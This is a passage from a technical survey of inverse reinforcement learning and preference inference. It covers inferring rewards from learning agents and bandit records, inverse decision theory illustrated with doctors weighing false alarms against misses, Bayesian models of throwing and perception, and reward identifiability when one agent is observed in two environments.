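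That seems to contradict Hong and colleagues, but the two papers measure reward errors differently. Hong and colleagues use the ordinary distance between reward parameters. Skalse and Abate object that this distance can be very small between two rewards with opposite rankings. It also counts doubling every reward as a large error, although doubling changes no ranking. They also object to the assumption that only one reward fits the data best.

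The difference matters most when an agent is nearly indifferent. With a noise level of 2, an agent that values two options at 0.01 and 0 picks the first 50.1 per cent of the time. If the values are swapped, it picks the first 49.9 per cent of the time. An error of a quarter of a percentage point in the assumed model can therefore reverse the inferred ranking. This mistake is tiny by the ordinary distance and reduces the agent's reward by only 0.01 per choice, but it is the largest possible by Skalse and Abate's distance, which ignores the size of the rewards.

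## Watching an agent while it learns, from 2019

An agent can also choose badly because it doesn't yet know what its options are worth. Such mistakes stop as the agent learns, and how soon depends on how much reward each one loses.

Suppose the diner who is new in town can eat at restaurants A, B and C, where meals are worth 5, 3 and 0 on average but vary from night to night. The error in an average of $n$ visits shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the number of visits needed to detect a gap is proportional to one over the gap squared. C's gap from A is two and a half times B's, so the diner can give up on C after about a sixth as many visits as B requires. An observer who knows how much evidence the diner wants before giving up on a restaurant can infer the gap from the number of visits, but only if the diner had to learn the values by visiting.

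Guo and colleagues point out that Russell asked in 1998 whether an observer could infer an agent's rewards by watching it while it learns instead of afterwards. Methods for doing so appeared two decades later.

### From one policy to the next

Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, assumed that the agent improves its policy in steps. In each step, it works out the value of every action on the assumption that it will follow its current policy $\pi_1$ afterwards. It then adopts a new policy $\pi_2$ that chooses by softmax among these values. If the observer knows both policies, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the noise level, a single step reveals the reward up to potential shaping. At a noise level of 1, the formula is

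$$\bar r(s,a) = \log \pi_2(a\mid s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[D(s')\mid s,a], \qquad D(s) = \sum_a \pi_1(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi_1(a\mid s)}{\pi_2(a\mid s)}.$$

Here $D(s)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies. The derivation starts from the softmax rule, which makes $\log\pi_2(a\mid s)$ equal to the action's value minus a number that depends only on the state. Potential shaping changes values in the same way, so $\log\pi_2$ gives the old policy's values under a shaped reward. Subtracting the discounted future from those values leaves the shaped reward. Once the agent has finished learning, the two policies are the same, $D$ is zero, and the formula returns the log probabilities, as in the earlier methods.

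In the earlier two-state example, suppose the agent begins by choosing at random. After one improvement, it switches out of A 61 per cent of the time and stays in B 81 per cent of the time. An observer who knows that switching has a reward of 0 can use the formula to get the correct rewards for staying, 0 in A and 1 in B, but one who assumes that the agent has finished learning gets 0.10 and 0.90.

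Watching more learning steps does not remove the ambiguity from potential shaping. Jacq and colleagues prove that the true and shaped rewards lead to the same next policy from any starting policy, so they produce the same learning history.

In practice the observer sees the agent's actions but not its policies, so Jacq and colleagues estimate each policy from the actions and fit one reward to all the steps. They tested this in a small simulated grid with 1,000 actions per step. The observer's model assumed a noise level of 0.7, while the true level was 0.3. They then trained a second agent on the inferred reward and scored it on the true one, where the highest possible score was 5.68.

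| How the watched agent learned | Its best score | Score of the second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement, as assumed | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps towards the best policy | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The second agent also outperformed the watched one with three of four simulated robots. With the fourth, a one-legged hopper, it did worse than the first policy the observer had seen. Jacq and colleagues suspect that the hopper fell over so often early in training that falling looked rewarding. As with the simulated ant, a high score shows that the inferred reward is useful but not that it is correct.

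*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) dropped the assumption that every step is an improvement, since both people and algorithms have setbacks. It assumed instead that the agent changes its policy parameters in the direction that raises its expected reward fastest. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, so each change in the parameters is a known matrix times the unknown weights, and the observer can find the weights by least squares.

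For example, suppose an agent chooses by softmax among options A, B and C, worth 5, 3 and 0, with one adjustable parameter per option, and starts by choosing each with probability one third. The expected reward increases fastest when each parameter changes in proportion to its option's probability times the amount by which the option's reward exceeds the average. With a learning rate of 1, the parameters change by 0.78, 0.11 and −0.89. A's change exceeds the other two by 0.67 and 1.67, and dividing these differences by one third gives the reward gaps of 2 and 5. An observer who doesn't know the learning rate can recover only the relative sizes of the gaps, because the learning rate multiplies the rewards.

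This method's finite-sample guarantee requires that different weights predict different changes. That condition fails if the features can express potential shaping, which leaves the direction of improvement unchanged. When the observer has to estimate the matrix from the agent's behaviour, part of the error bound shrinks only with more data on each policy, not with more learning steps. This part made no visible difference in the grid experiments.

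Ramponi and colleagues recovered good rewards from four kinds of learner in a grid, including three that don't follow the gradient. The method of Jacq and colleagues failed on the gradient learner. The newer method also succeeded with the hopper, but its task there was easier because it had to weigh only two features, the distance moved and the effort spent, while the older method had to fit a neural network.

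### Helping someone who is still learning

An observer who helps a learning agent also affects what the agent learns. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study this in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*. In each round, the agent suggests an option, the assistant picks that option or another, and the agent sees the reward. The assistant sees the agent's suggestions but not the rewards.

An agent that knows its rewards is easy to help, because the assistant can pick whatever the agent has suggested most often. For the softmax agent with values of 5, 3 and 0 and a noise level of 2, the paper's bound limits total regret to 33, no matter how many rounds they play. On its own, the agent loses 0.8 per round.

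The same assistant can fail with an agent that is still learning. Suppose the agent always suggests the option with the best average so far, and its first try of the better option goes badly. It then suggests the worse option, the assistant agrees, and neither ever returns to the better one. Chan and colleagues prove that this can happen often enough to keep the average regret above zero. An assistant that takes the agent's learning into account can try every option from time to time, at ever longer intervals, and otherwise pick the most frequent suggestion. This works if the agent suggests the option with the best average so far more often than any other.

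A poor learner can be easier to help than a good one. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, and an agent repeats an option after a 1 and switches after a 0. This agent never settles on the best option, but the assistant can infer the previous reward from each suggestion, so it can do as well as if it saw the rewards itself. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, this agent and its assistant had an average regret of 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best learner working alone.

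Chan and colleagues also tested how ignoring learning affects the inference of rewards. They simulated five kinds of learner and an observer who saw five choices from each but assumed that the agent already knew its rewards. For three of the five, the observer gave the true rewards less probability than before seeing any choices. When an assistant trained to help one kind of learner was paired with a different kind, it lowered that learner's reward in 11 of 20 combinations. Because all the learners were simulated, the experiments don't show which of these models, if any, fits people.

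### What the last switch reveals

Guo and colleagues proved how accurately an observer can estimate rewards from a single record of a learning agent. In their inverse bandit problem, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the record covers $T$ rounds.

They first set a minimum for the error that applies whatever algorithm the agent uses, even if the observer knows that algorithm. Take any bandit whose arms pay 0 or 1, with averages between 0.25 and 0.75, and let $n_i$ be the number of times the agent is expected to try a suboptimal arm $i$. There is then a second bandit, identical except for the average reward of arm $i$, such that every estimation method has an expected error of at least

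$$\frac{1}{16}\min\left(1, \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_i}}\right)$$

on one of the two. The agent's choices can differ between the bandits only because of the rewards it got from arm $i$, and $n_i$ rewards are too few to detect a difference much smaller than $1/\sqrt{n_i}$. The limit would be the same if the observer could see the rewards, so an observer cannot learn more about an arm than the agent's own experience would show.

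Guo and colleagues then built estimators that come close to this limit for two standard algorithms. Both attach a *confidence width* to each arm's average so far, which measures how far that average might be from the truth. After $n$ tries it is

$$C(n) = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n}}.$$

A *successive-elimination* agent tries all the remaining arms in turn and drops an arm as soon as its average falls two widths below the best. The observer therefore estimates the gap as twice the width at the arm's last try.

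An *upper-confidence-bound* agent adds each arm's width to its average and picks the arm with the highest total. It may occasionally return to a bad arm, because that arm's width stays large while the best arm's width shrinks. The observer assumes that the arm the agent tried most often is the best one, and looks for the last time the agent tried the bad arm and later went back to the best. The bad arm had the higher total just before this switch and the best arm had it soon after, so the totals must have been nearly equal. The difference between the averages is therefore about equal to the difference between the widths, which the observer can calculate from the choices alone.

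Suppose the best arm pays 1 three-quarters of the time and another pays 1 a quarter of the time, a gap of 0.5. Over a million rounds, the best arm's width becomes negligible, so the agent stops trying the other arm when $C(n)$ is about 0.5. That happens after

$$n \approx \frac{2\ln T}{0.5^2} = \frac{2 \times 13.8}{0.25} \approx 110$$

tries. If the record shows 110 tries, the widths are 0.501 and 0.005, and the estimated gap is 0.496. With a gap of 0.25, the agent would have made about 440 tries.

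The estimate has an error because it tracks the agent's averages, which are uncertain. After 110 tries, the worse arm's average is typically off by about 0.04. The theoretical minimum error of 0.006 is correct, but it is far below the error the observer can expect.

A longer record barely helps, because the agent soon has little reason to try the bad arm. If it plays a trillion rounds instead of a million, it tries that arm only twice as many times, about 220, and the typical error falls from 0.04 to 0.03. Cutting the error from 0.04 to 0.004 would take a hundred times as many tries as the agent makes in a million rounds, and it would need $10^{600}$ rounds to make them.

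For both algorithms, Guo and colleagues prove that the expected error is at most

$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(n_i\sqrt{K})}{n_i}},$$

where $K$ is the number of arms and $c$ is a fixed constant. Apart from constants, this exceeds the minimum only by a logarithmic factor. The estimators are therefore consistent, even though the errors shrink very slowly.

Agents that explore more are easier to learn from. Guo and colleagues also consider agents with wider confidence widths, whose total regret grows like a power of $T$ instead of $\log T$. With a power of 0.25, the agent in the example tries the bad arm about 980 times in a million rounds. Its regret rises from about 55 to 490, and the observer's typical error falls from 0.04 to 0.014. With two arms, the achievable error is proportional to $\sqrt{\text{gap}/\text{regret}}$, up to logarithmic factors. In simulations with two arms, the squared error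 fell almost exactly in inverse proportion to the regret. With four arms, larger gaps were harder to estimate because the agent stopped trying the worst arms sooner.

Guo and colleagues also tested the method on battery charging, where engineers use bandit algorithms to find the charging protocol that makes a battery last longest. The order of the experiments might reveal how good every protocol is without repeating them. The test used lifetimes fitted to real experiments and physical simulations, but a simulated agent chose the protocols. With 20 protocols, the estimates improved as the record of choices grew. Protocols were easier to assess at low temperatures than at high ones, because their lifetimes were closer and the agent needed more tests to tell them apart. The best expected lifetime was only about 7 per cent longer than the worst at low temperatures, but about twice as long at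 high temperatures.

### Options that share features

The slow progress comes partly from treating every arm as unrelated to the others. *One Shot Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Guha, James and colleagues, 2024) studies arms whose rewards are weighted sums of $d$ known features, as when a film's appeal depends on its genre and length. Every choice then gives information about the same $d$ weights.

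The agent works in phases. At the end of each phase, it drops every option that seems to fall short of the best by more than a threshold, which halves after each phase. An option dropped in the last phase must be almost as good as the best, so the observer knows its reward to within a small margin. The observer picks $d$ of these options whose features point in different directions and finds the weights by least squares.

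The error shrinks in proportion to $T^{-(\omega-1)/(2\omega)}$, where $\omega>1$ measures how smoothly the options surround the best one. If $\omega$ is 2, a record 10,000 times as long cuts the error to a tenth. As $\omega$ grows, the same increase in length cuts the error by a factor approaching 100. No method can improve on that limiting rate, apart from logarithmic factors, because a lower bound on the error is proportional to $\sqrt{d/T}$. The error shrinks much faster than with unrelated arms because the agent always has closer alternatives left to compare. This result requires options packed densely around the best one, and the observer must know which options remained in each phase.

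Guha and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose tastes came from real film and music ratings. For films, the observer's relative error in the weights rose from 29 per cent with two features to 50 per cent with eight. The agent, which saw the ratings, had final errors of 0.4 per cent with two features and 46 per cent with eight. For music with eight features, the observer's error was 40 per cent and the agent's was 59 per cent. The agent's final estimate used only the ratings from its last phase.

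### When the observer does not know the algorithm

The estimators for elimination and confidence-bound agents require the observer to know which algorithm the agent uses. This assumption is reasonable for documented software but not for a person. Two results from Guo and colleagues show why knowing only that the agent has low regret is not enough to estimate the rewards.

The first concerns an *explore-then-commit* agent, which picks arms at random for about $T^{2/3}$ rounds and then always takes the one with the best average. In a million rounds, it explores for 10,000. If it commits to the best arm, its regret averages at most 0.01 per round, and in general the average goes to zero as $T$ grows. But because the agent explores at random for a fixed number of rounds, the record shows which arm had the best average but not how much worse the others were. The search engine in the advertising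 studies could learn more from low regret because it could calculate what other bids would have earned.

Guo and colleagues show that one estimator of an arm's gap, which uses only the number of times the agent tries the arm, is not consistent. Many good algorithms try worse arms less often, about $c\ln T/\Delta^2$ times for an arm with gap $\Delta$. To use the estimator, the observer guesses $c$ and solves for $\Delta$. A successive-elimination agent gives up on the arm in the example after about 440 tries, because it waits for a difference of two widths. An observer who mistakes it for an upper-confidence-bound agent infers a gap of 0.25 instead of 0.5, and the estimate remains half the true gap however long the record is.

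If the observer knows the type of algorithm but not the constant in its confidence widths, all the estimated gaps are wrong by the same factor. The observer can still tell that one arm falls short by twice as much as another. When the constant $c$ differs from arm to arm, even such comparisons fail. (Work since 2023 avoids the problem by letting the observer vary what the agent is paid.)

### Beliefs instead of true averages

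A learning agent acts on its current estimates, which may be wrong. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, therefore try to recover those estimates instead of the true average rewards. They consider agents that choose at random, with probabilities that depend on their beliefs. The best-known example is *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent picks each option with the probability it assigns to that option being the best. The observer doesn't need to know the agent's exact algorithm, as long as that algorithm is close to a reference model the observer can invert.

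In the reference model, the agent believes that option $a$ is worth $\mu_a$ on average, with an uncertainty (standard deviation) of $\sigma_a$. It picks the option with probability

$$q_a = v\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\kappa}{\sigma_a}\right),$$

where $v$ is a known increasing function and $\kappa$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Inverting $v$ gives $\mu_a = \sigma_a v^{-1}(q_a) + \kappa$. The observer doesn't know $\kappa$, but it cancels when the observer compares an option with the one the agent picked most often, marked with a star:

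$$\mu_* - \mu_a = \sigma_* v^{-1}(q_*) - \sigma_a v^{-1}(q_a).$$

To use this formula, the observer needs the choice probabilities and the uncertainties. The uncertainties depend only on how often the agent has tried each option, the variances and covariances of its initial beliefs, and the variance of the noise in the rewards. If the initial beliefs are independent with variance 1, and the noise variance is also 1, then $\sigma_a = 1/\sqrt{1+n_a}$ after $n_a$ tries. Suppose an agent has tried option A 24 times and option B 8 times, and now picks A with a probability of 80 per cent. Its uncertainties are 0.2 for A and 0.33 for B. If $v$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $v^{-1}$ gives 0.84 for A and −0.84 for B, so the agent believes that A is better by 0.45. If the noise variance were 4, the same choices would imply that the agent believes A is better by 0.80.

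Small errors in the probabilities matter more as the agent settles on one option. In this example, raising A's probability from 80 to 80.09 per cent changes the inferred gap from 0.449 to 0.451. With the same uncertainties, raising it from 99.90 to 99.99 per cent changes the gap from 1.65 to 1.98, a change about 200 times as large. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only rounds in which the agent picked an option other than its usual one and both options had at least a minimum probability.

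The probabilities are also hard to estimate, because a single choice gives little information about them. One solution is to watch an agent that updates its beliefs only between batches of choices, so the observer can count how often it picks each option within a batch. With four options, 20,000 rounds and batches of 1,000, the paper's bound implies that all the estimated probabilities are within 6.4 percentage points of the truth, with 95 per cent confidence. The paper's guarantee then covers only rounds in which both options have a probability above 13 per cent. Larger batches give better estimates but make the agent learn more slowly.

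Petriconi and colleagues tested the inversion on simulated agents with four options. Three of the agents used algorithms that differ from the reference model, including Thompson sampling. The tests gave the observer the exact choice probabilities and used only rounds in which two options each had a probability of at least 40 per cent. The average error over these rounds levelled off once the agents had mostly settled on one option, and errors stayed limited when the observer used the wrong function $v$. They also report an error averaged over all rounds, which keeps falling as the agent settles. That decline is not evidence of better estimates, because unusable rounds count as having no error.

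## Decisions made under uncertainty, from 2021

Unlike the diner in the restaurant example, who doesn't know what each option is worth, some agents know exactly how good or bad every outcome would be but not which outcome their choice will bring. An emergency doctor may be sure that missing a heart attack is worse than treating a healthy patient, yet unsure which patients are having one. An observer who sees whom the doctor treats can try to infer how the doctor weighs the two mistakes. Kalatu Davies, Richard Swartz and colleagues introduced this problem in 2005 and 2006 as *inverse decision theory*. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) worked out how many decisions the observer needs and found that the agent's uncertainty makes the inference easier.

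### From four costs to one number

Each patient is either sick or healthy, and the doctor either treats or doesn't, so there are four possible costs. Suppose leaving a healthy patient alone costs 0, treating a healthy patient costs 3, treating a sick one costs 1 and leaving a sick one untreated costs 10. A false alarm then costs 3 more than the right decision would have, and a miss costs 9 more. Only the ratio of these two differences affects what the doctor should do. The doctor's preferences therefore reduce to the false alarm's share of the total:

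$$c = \frac{3}{3+9} = 0.25.$$

Let $q$ be the probability that a patient is sick, given everything the doctor knows. With the two differences rescaled to $c$ and $1-c$, the expected loss is $(1-q)c$ from treating and $q(1-c)$ from not treating. Treating is at least as good when $q(1-c) \ge (1-q)c$, which simplifies to $q \ge c$. This doctor treats only patients whose risk is at least 25 per cent.

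The observer can find $c$ from the risk at which the doctor's decisions switch. If the doctor sends home a patient with a risk of 22 per cent and treats one with a risk of 27 per cent, $c$ is between 0.22 and 0.27.

Clear-cut cases give no information about $c$. If tests always settled the diagnosis, $q$ would always be 0 or 1, and every doctor would treat the sick and send the healthy home, whatever their $c$. Laidlaw and Russell prove that in this situation, for any estimation method and any margin below 0.25, there is a value of $c$ for which the estimate is off by at least that margin at least half the time, however many decisions the method uses. The same problem arises with the perfect maximiser that always takes option A. Uncertain cases help because the doctor faces a different gamble at each level of risk, and each decision rules out some values of $c$.

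### How many decisions it takes

For an error of at most $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, the observer needs no more than

$$m = \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{p\,\epsilon}$$

decisions, where $p$ is the density of cases near the threshold. More exactly, a share of at least $p\epsilon$ of all patients must have a risk within $\epsilon$ above $c$, and the same share a risk within $\epsilon$ below it. The proof is short. The estimate can't be off by more than $\epsilon$ once the record contains one patient from each of these two ranges. The chance that $m$ patients all fall outside a given range is at most $(1-p\epsilon)^m \le e^{-p\epsilon m}$, and the formula makes this $\delta/2$.

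If risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, $p$ is 1, and 74 decisions are enough for an error of at most 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. If only a tenth as many patients are close calls, $p$ is 0.1 and the number rises to 738.

Halving the error takes twice as many of this doctor's decisions, because they contain no noise to average out. For a softmax agent, it takes about four times as many.

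Any method that uses fewer than $\log(1/2\delta)/(8p\epsilon)$ decisions will, on some decision problem, miss by at least $\epsilon$ with probability greater than $\delta$. In the two examples this minimum is about 6 and 58 decisions, well below 74 and 738, but it depends on $p$ and $\epsilon$ in the same way, so no method can improve on that dependence.

The guarantee assumes that the doctor never makes a mistake. If the doctor sends home a patient with a risk of 22 per cent and treats another with a risk of 10 per cent, no value of $c$ fits both decisions. The observer must also know every patient's true risk, which Laidlaw and Russell admit is rarely the case in practice.

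### Doctors who ignore information

If an agent's mistakes could take any form, its choices would be compatible with any goal, so Laidlaw and Russell restrict the mistakes. They assume that the agent uses the best rule from a limited set. For a doctor, the set might be the rules that depend only on blood pressure and heart rate.

Suppose a hurried doctor never looks at the electrocardiogram. The doctor treats a patient whose full record implies a risk of 10 per cent and sends home another whose record implies 60 per cent. No value of $c$ fits both decisions if the risks are computed from the full records. But if blood pressure and heart rate alone imply risks of 30 and 20 per cent respectively, any $c$ between 0.2 and 0.3 fits. An observer who knows what the doctor ignores can therefore recompute the risks and proceed as before. The formula for the number of decisions stays the same, except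 that $p$ is now the density of the recomputed risks. The method extends to other limited sets of rules, as long as raising $c$ only turns treatments into refusals.

A doctor may have a good reason to skip an electrocardiogram, such as the time it takes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) studies agents that choose how much information to gather. It gives necessary and sufficient conditions under which some utility function and some cost of information explain the agents' actions, much as Afriat did for shoppers.

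If the observer doesn't know what the doctor ignores, the number of decisions needed grows as $1/\epsilon^2$ instead of $1/\epsilon$. Laidlaw and Russell show why with two doctors who see the same two measurements. One ignores the second measurement and the other gives it a little weight. With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $p = 0.1$, their values of $c$ are 0.5 and 0.64, yet they disagree about only one patient in 200. Halving $\epsilon$ roughly halves the difference in $c$ but makes disagreements a quarter as frequent.

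The number of decisions needed also grows with the variety of rules the doctor might be using. If the doctor relies on only a few of the available measurements, it grows only with the logarithm of the number available. The exact number of decisions needed is still unknown, because the best known upper and lower bounds don't match.

The result for unknown rules also needs a smoothness condition. If another set of rules can almost reproduce the doctor's decisions, it must also be able to almost reproduce the decisions the doctor would make with a slightly different $c$. In some cases $c$ is not identifiable without this condition. The condition is hard to check because it involves the doctor's actual rule.

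Assuming only that the doctor's average cost is close to the lowest possible is not enough to identify $c$. Suppose risks are spread evenly and the doctor treats everyone with a risk of at least 45 per cent. This is optimal for a doctor with a $c$ of 0.45. A doctor with a $c$ of 0.55 should not treat the patients between 45 and 55 per cent, but because their risks are close to 55 per cent, treating them adds only 0.005 to the average cost per patient, about 4 per cent of the minimum. With more data, we can estimate the switch point more precisely, but we still cannot tell these two doctors apart.

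In general, if the observer allows for an excess cost of $\Delta$ per patient, $c$ can be as far as $\sqrt{2\Delta/p}$ from the switch point. Reducing $\Delta$ by a factor of 100 therefore narrows the range only by a factor of 10. For the same reason, a bidder with low regret could have any of a range of values.

### Wrong beliefs look like different costs

So far the doctor has judged the risks correctly given the information used. Now suppose a doctor minds both mistakes equally, so that $c$ is 0.5, but overestimates the risk by doubling the true odds. This doctor treats when $2q/(1-q) \ge 1$, so whenever the true risk is at least one third. An observer who assumes the doctor's beliefs are correct infers that $c$ is one third, and concludes that the doctor minds false alarms half as much as misses.

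The switch point determines only the ratio of the relative harm of a false alarm to the factor by which the doctor distorts the odds. All three doctors in the table start treating at a true risk of one third.

| Cost of a false alarm relative to a miss | Doctor's view of the odds | Switch point if given the true risks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Twice the true odds | 50% |
| Half | Correct | 33% |
| A quarter | Half the true odds | 20% |

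We can't tell the three doctors apart from their decisions, however many we observe, but they will react differently if their hospital introduces an accurate risk calculator. One will treat fewer patients, one will treat more, and one won't change.

The same ambiguity affects a fairness test that Laidlaw and Russell propose. They suggest estimating $c$ separately for groups such as patients with and without insurance, to see whether a doctor applies the same standard to both. A doctor who applies the same standard but overestimates the risk in one group would fail this test.

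Economists usually deal with the problem by assuming that agents' beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong identifying assumption, and note that an observer who knows the reward can instead infer the beliefs. They describe a 2025 study in which Anderson and colleagues inferred professional tennis players' beliefs about how serve direction affects their chance of winning the game. It is reasonable to assume that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, so the observer can attribute the choice of serve to beliefs. Anderson and colleagues also had to restrict the form those beliefs could take.

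### Throwing short of the target

Psychologists have the same difficulty when they study perception and movement. Someone who throws a bean bag short of its target may believe the target is closer than it is, or may want to save effort. In *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014) warned that different combinations of beliefs, sensory noise and costs can produce indistinguishable behaviour.

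Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors*, infer beliefs and costs together. In their model, a person sees the distance imperfectly and combines this impression with a prior belief about where targets tend to be. The person then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, allowing for unsteady movements. A simplified version shows how an experiment can separate beliefs from costs. If the distance looks like $m$, the prior belief is centred on $\mu_0$, and the person aims at a fraction $f$ of the believed distance to save effort, the aim $a$ satisfies

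$$\log a = \log f + w\log\mu_0 + (1-w)\log m, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_0^2+\sigma^2}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the noise in the person's vision and $\sigma_0$ is the spread of the prior belief. The weight $w$ on the prior belief rises as vision gets worse. The observer can estimate $w$ from how closely the aim follows the distance, but $f$ and $\mu_0$ appear only in the sum $\log f + w\log\mu_0$.

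Suppose $\sigma$ and $\sigma_0$ are both 0.2, so $w$ is 0.5. Ann expects targets at around 2.56 metres and doesn't mind effort. Ben expects them at around 4 metres but aims at 80 per cent of the distance he estimates. When a target looks 4 metres away, both aim at 3.2 metres, and their aims also match at every other distance. If better lighting halves the noise, $w$ falls to 0.2. For the same target, Ann now relies more on what she sees and aims at 3.66 metres, while Ben still aims at 3.2.

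This doesn't work for the doctors. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the evidence, so if a doctor doubles the prior odds by overestimating how common heart attacks are, the final odds are also doubled, whether the test is good or bad. The throwing task is more informative because the weight of the prior belief changes with the noise and the person's response can take any value.

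Straub and colleagues simulated 45 throws at each of two noise levels and could estimate both the prior belief and the cost of effort with good precision. With 90 throws at a single noise level, the two estimates were less certain and harder to separate. The method works only if beliefs or costs stay the same when the noise changes.

Like Rust's method for the bus engines, this one has to solve the agent's decision problem again for every candidate set of parameters. Straub and colleagues trained a neural network to supply the solutions. Training took ten minutes, and analyzing a typical record of 60 responses then took ten seconds.

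They then applied the method to people in three published experiments. One person who threw bean bags overshot near targets and undershot far ones, which they explained by a prior belief centred close to the true average distance of 2.15 metres. Another person slid a virtual puck towards a target, and they could not tell from the data which of the candidate cost functions was correct. A third had to produce a given force, and the inferred prior belief depended heavily on which cost function the observer assumed.

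Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf (2025), in *Revisiting Cost Functions in Sensorimotor Decision-Making*, analysed all the participants in each task together and added experiments on reproducing time intervals and cycling distances. In all five tasks, asymmetric costs described the behaviour better than the common assumption that the cost of a miss grows with the square of the error, equally in both directions. In four of the tasks, the best-fitting cost function included effort. Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf (2026), in *People's cost functions in sensorimotor decision-making reveal complex effort costs*, found the same pattern. They also report that in most tasks people's inferred beliefs agreed well with the targets they faced, and this agreement gives the inferred beliefs some support. But for the force and puck tasks, the 2025 analysis left a wide range of possible values for both the group's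 prior beliefs and its effort costs, and Niehues and colleagues recommend new experiments with several levels of noise to separate the two.

Theoretical results since 2024 give more reason for optimism about what such experiments can establish. *The Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perceptual Decision* reports that the observer can identify both the prior belief and how the senses encode a stimulus if the cost function is known. *Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Cognition*, a 2025 preprint, finds that Bayesian models are identifiable in principle under broad conditions, without advance knowledge of the prior belief or the encoding. However, even with a known quadratic cost, Straub and colleagues could not identify both the noise in a simulated person's vision and the spread of the prior belief from responses at a single noise level, so they had to give the model the true noise value.

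## What several environments reveal, from 2021

Potential shaping can't be detected from behaviour in one environment because each change in reward is cancelled by a change in the discounted value of the next state. The cancellation depends on the transition probabilities and the discount factor, so shaping that leaves behaviour unchanged in one environment usually changes it in another. Observing the same agent in both therefore makes it possible to rule out rewards that fit its behaviour in only one. In the throwing task, a second noise level made it possible to separate beliefs from costs in much the same way.

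### What the wrong reward costs

In the earlier two-state example, the only reward was 1, for staying in B. The shaped version gave −9 for entering B, 2 for staying there and 10 for leaving. As long as the exit from B works, a machine that maximises the shaped reward goes to B and stays there, which is also the best behaviour under the original reward.

If the exit breaks, so that switching in B leads back to B, the shaped reward wrongly favours switching. The machine still goes to B, because it loses 9 once but gains 10 at every later step. Once there, it switches for ever and never collects the true reward, which is the worst any policy could do.

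### Recovering the reward from two records

Cao and colleagues worked out when a second environment is enough. For a softmax agent with a noise level of 1, one environment leaves one free number per state, the value $V(s)$. If the agent has the same reward in both environments, then for every state and action

$$r(s,a) = \log\pi_i(a\mid s) + V_i(s) - \gamma_i\,\mathbb{E}_i[V_i(s')\mid s,a], \qquad i = 1, 2.$$

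Setting the two expressions equal gives linear equations in which only $V_1$ and $V_2$ are unknown. Cao and colleagues call two environments *value-distinguishing* if the equations

$$w_1(s) - \gamma_1\mathbb{E}_1[w_1(s')\mid s,a] = w_2(s) - \gamma_2\mathbb{E}_2[w_2(s')\mid s,a]$$

hold for all states and actions only when $w_1$ or $w_2$ is constant. They prove that the two policies then either determine the reward up to an added constant or show that no single reward fits both. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a plainer reading. Identification fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can turn the reward into the same new reward.

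This condition is hard to check directly. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an equivalent test that a computer can run. Let $T^i_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$. For each action, place $I-\gamma_1T^1_a$ beside $I-\gamma_2T^2_a$, then stack the resulting blocks. With $|S|$ states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the stacked matrix has rank $2|S|-1$, meaning that $2|S|-1$ of its rows are linearly independent.

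Here is the matrix for the two-state example. The exit works in the first environment but not in the second, and the discount factor is 0.9 in both.

| Row | A, exit works | B, exit works | A, exit broken | B, exit broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Stay in B | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Switch in A | 1 | −0.9 | 1 | −0.9 |
| Switch in B | −0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The "switch in A" row is ten times the "stay in A" row minus nine times the "stay in B" row. The other rows are independent, so the rank is 3, which is what the test requires for two states.

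The observer can now calculate the rewards. When the exit works, the agent stays in A 33.5 per cent of the time and in B 84.4 per cent. When the exit is broken, the figures are 29.6 and 73.1 per cent.

1. Staying has the same effect in both environments, so its log probability plus 0.1 times the state's value must be the same in both. A is therefore worth about 1.2 more, and B about 1.4 more, when the exit is broken.
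2. Switching in B leads to A in one environment and back to B in the other. Equating the two expressions for its reward shows that B was worth 0.76 more than A while the exit worked.
3. Substituting these values back gives equal rewards for staying in A and for both switches, and a reward 1 higher for staying in B.

Unlike the economists' remedy, this calculation doesn't require the observer to know any action's reward in advance. It assumes that the reward is the same in both environments, which the data can partly test. In a single environment, some reward fits whatever a softmax agent does. With these two environments, the other three percentages imply that the agent must stay in A 29.6 per cent of the time once the exit breaks. If it stays 40 per cent of the time, either its reward has changed or the model of the agent is wrong.

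Two environments can pass the test and still be too similar to be useful. If the exit from B fails only once in a hundred attempts, the rank is still 3, but step 2 divides by a number a hundred times smaller, which magnifies any error in the estimated probabilities. Even a tiny error in the transition probabilities can change the rank, so Rolland and colleagues give a stricter version of the test for estimated transitions.

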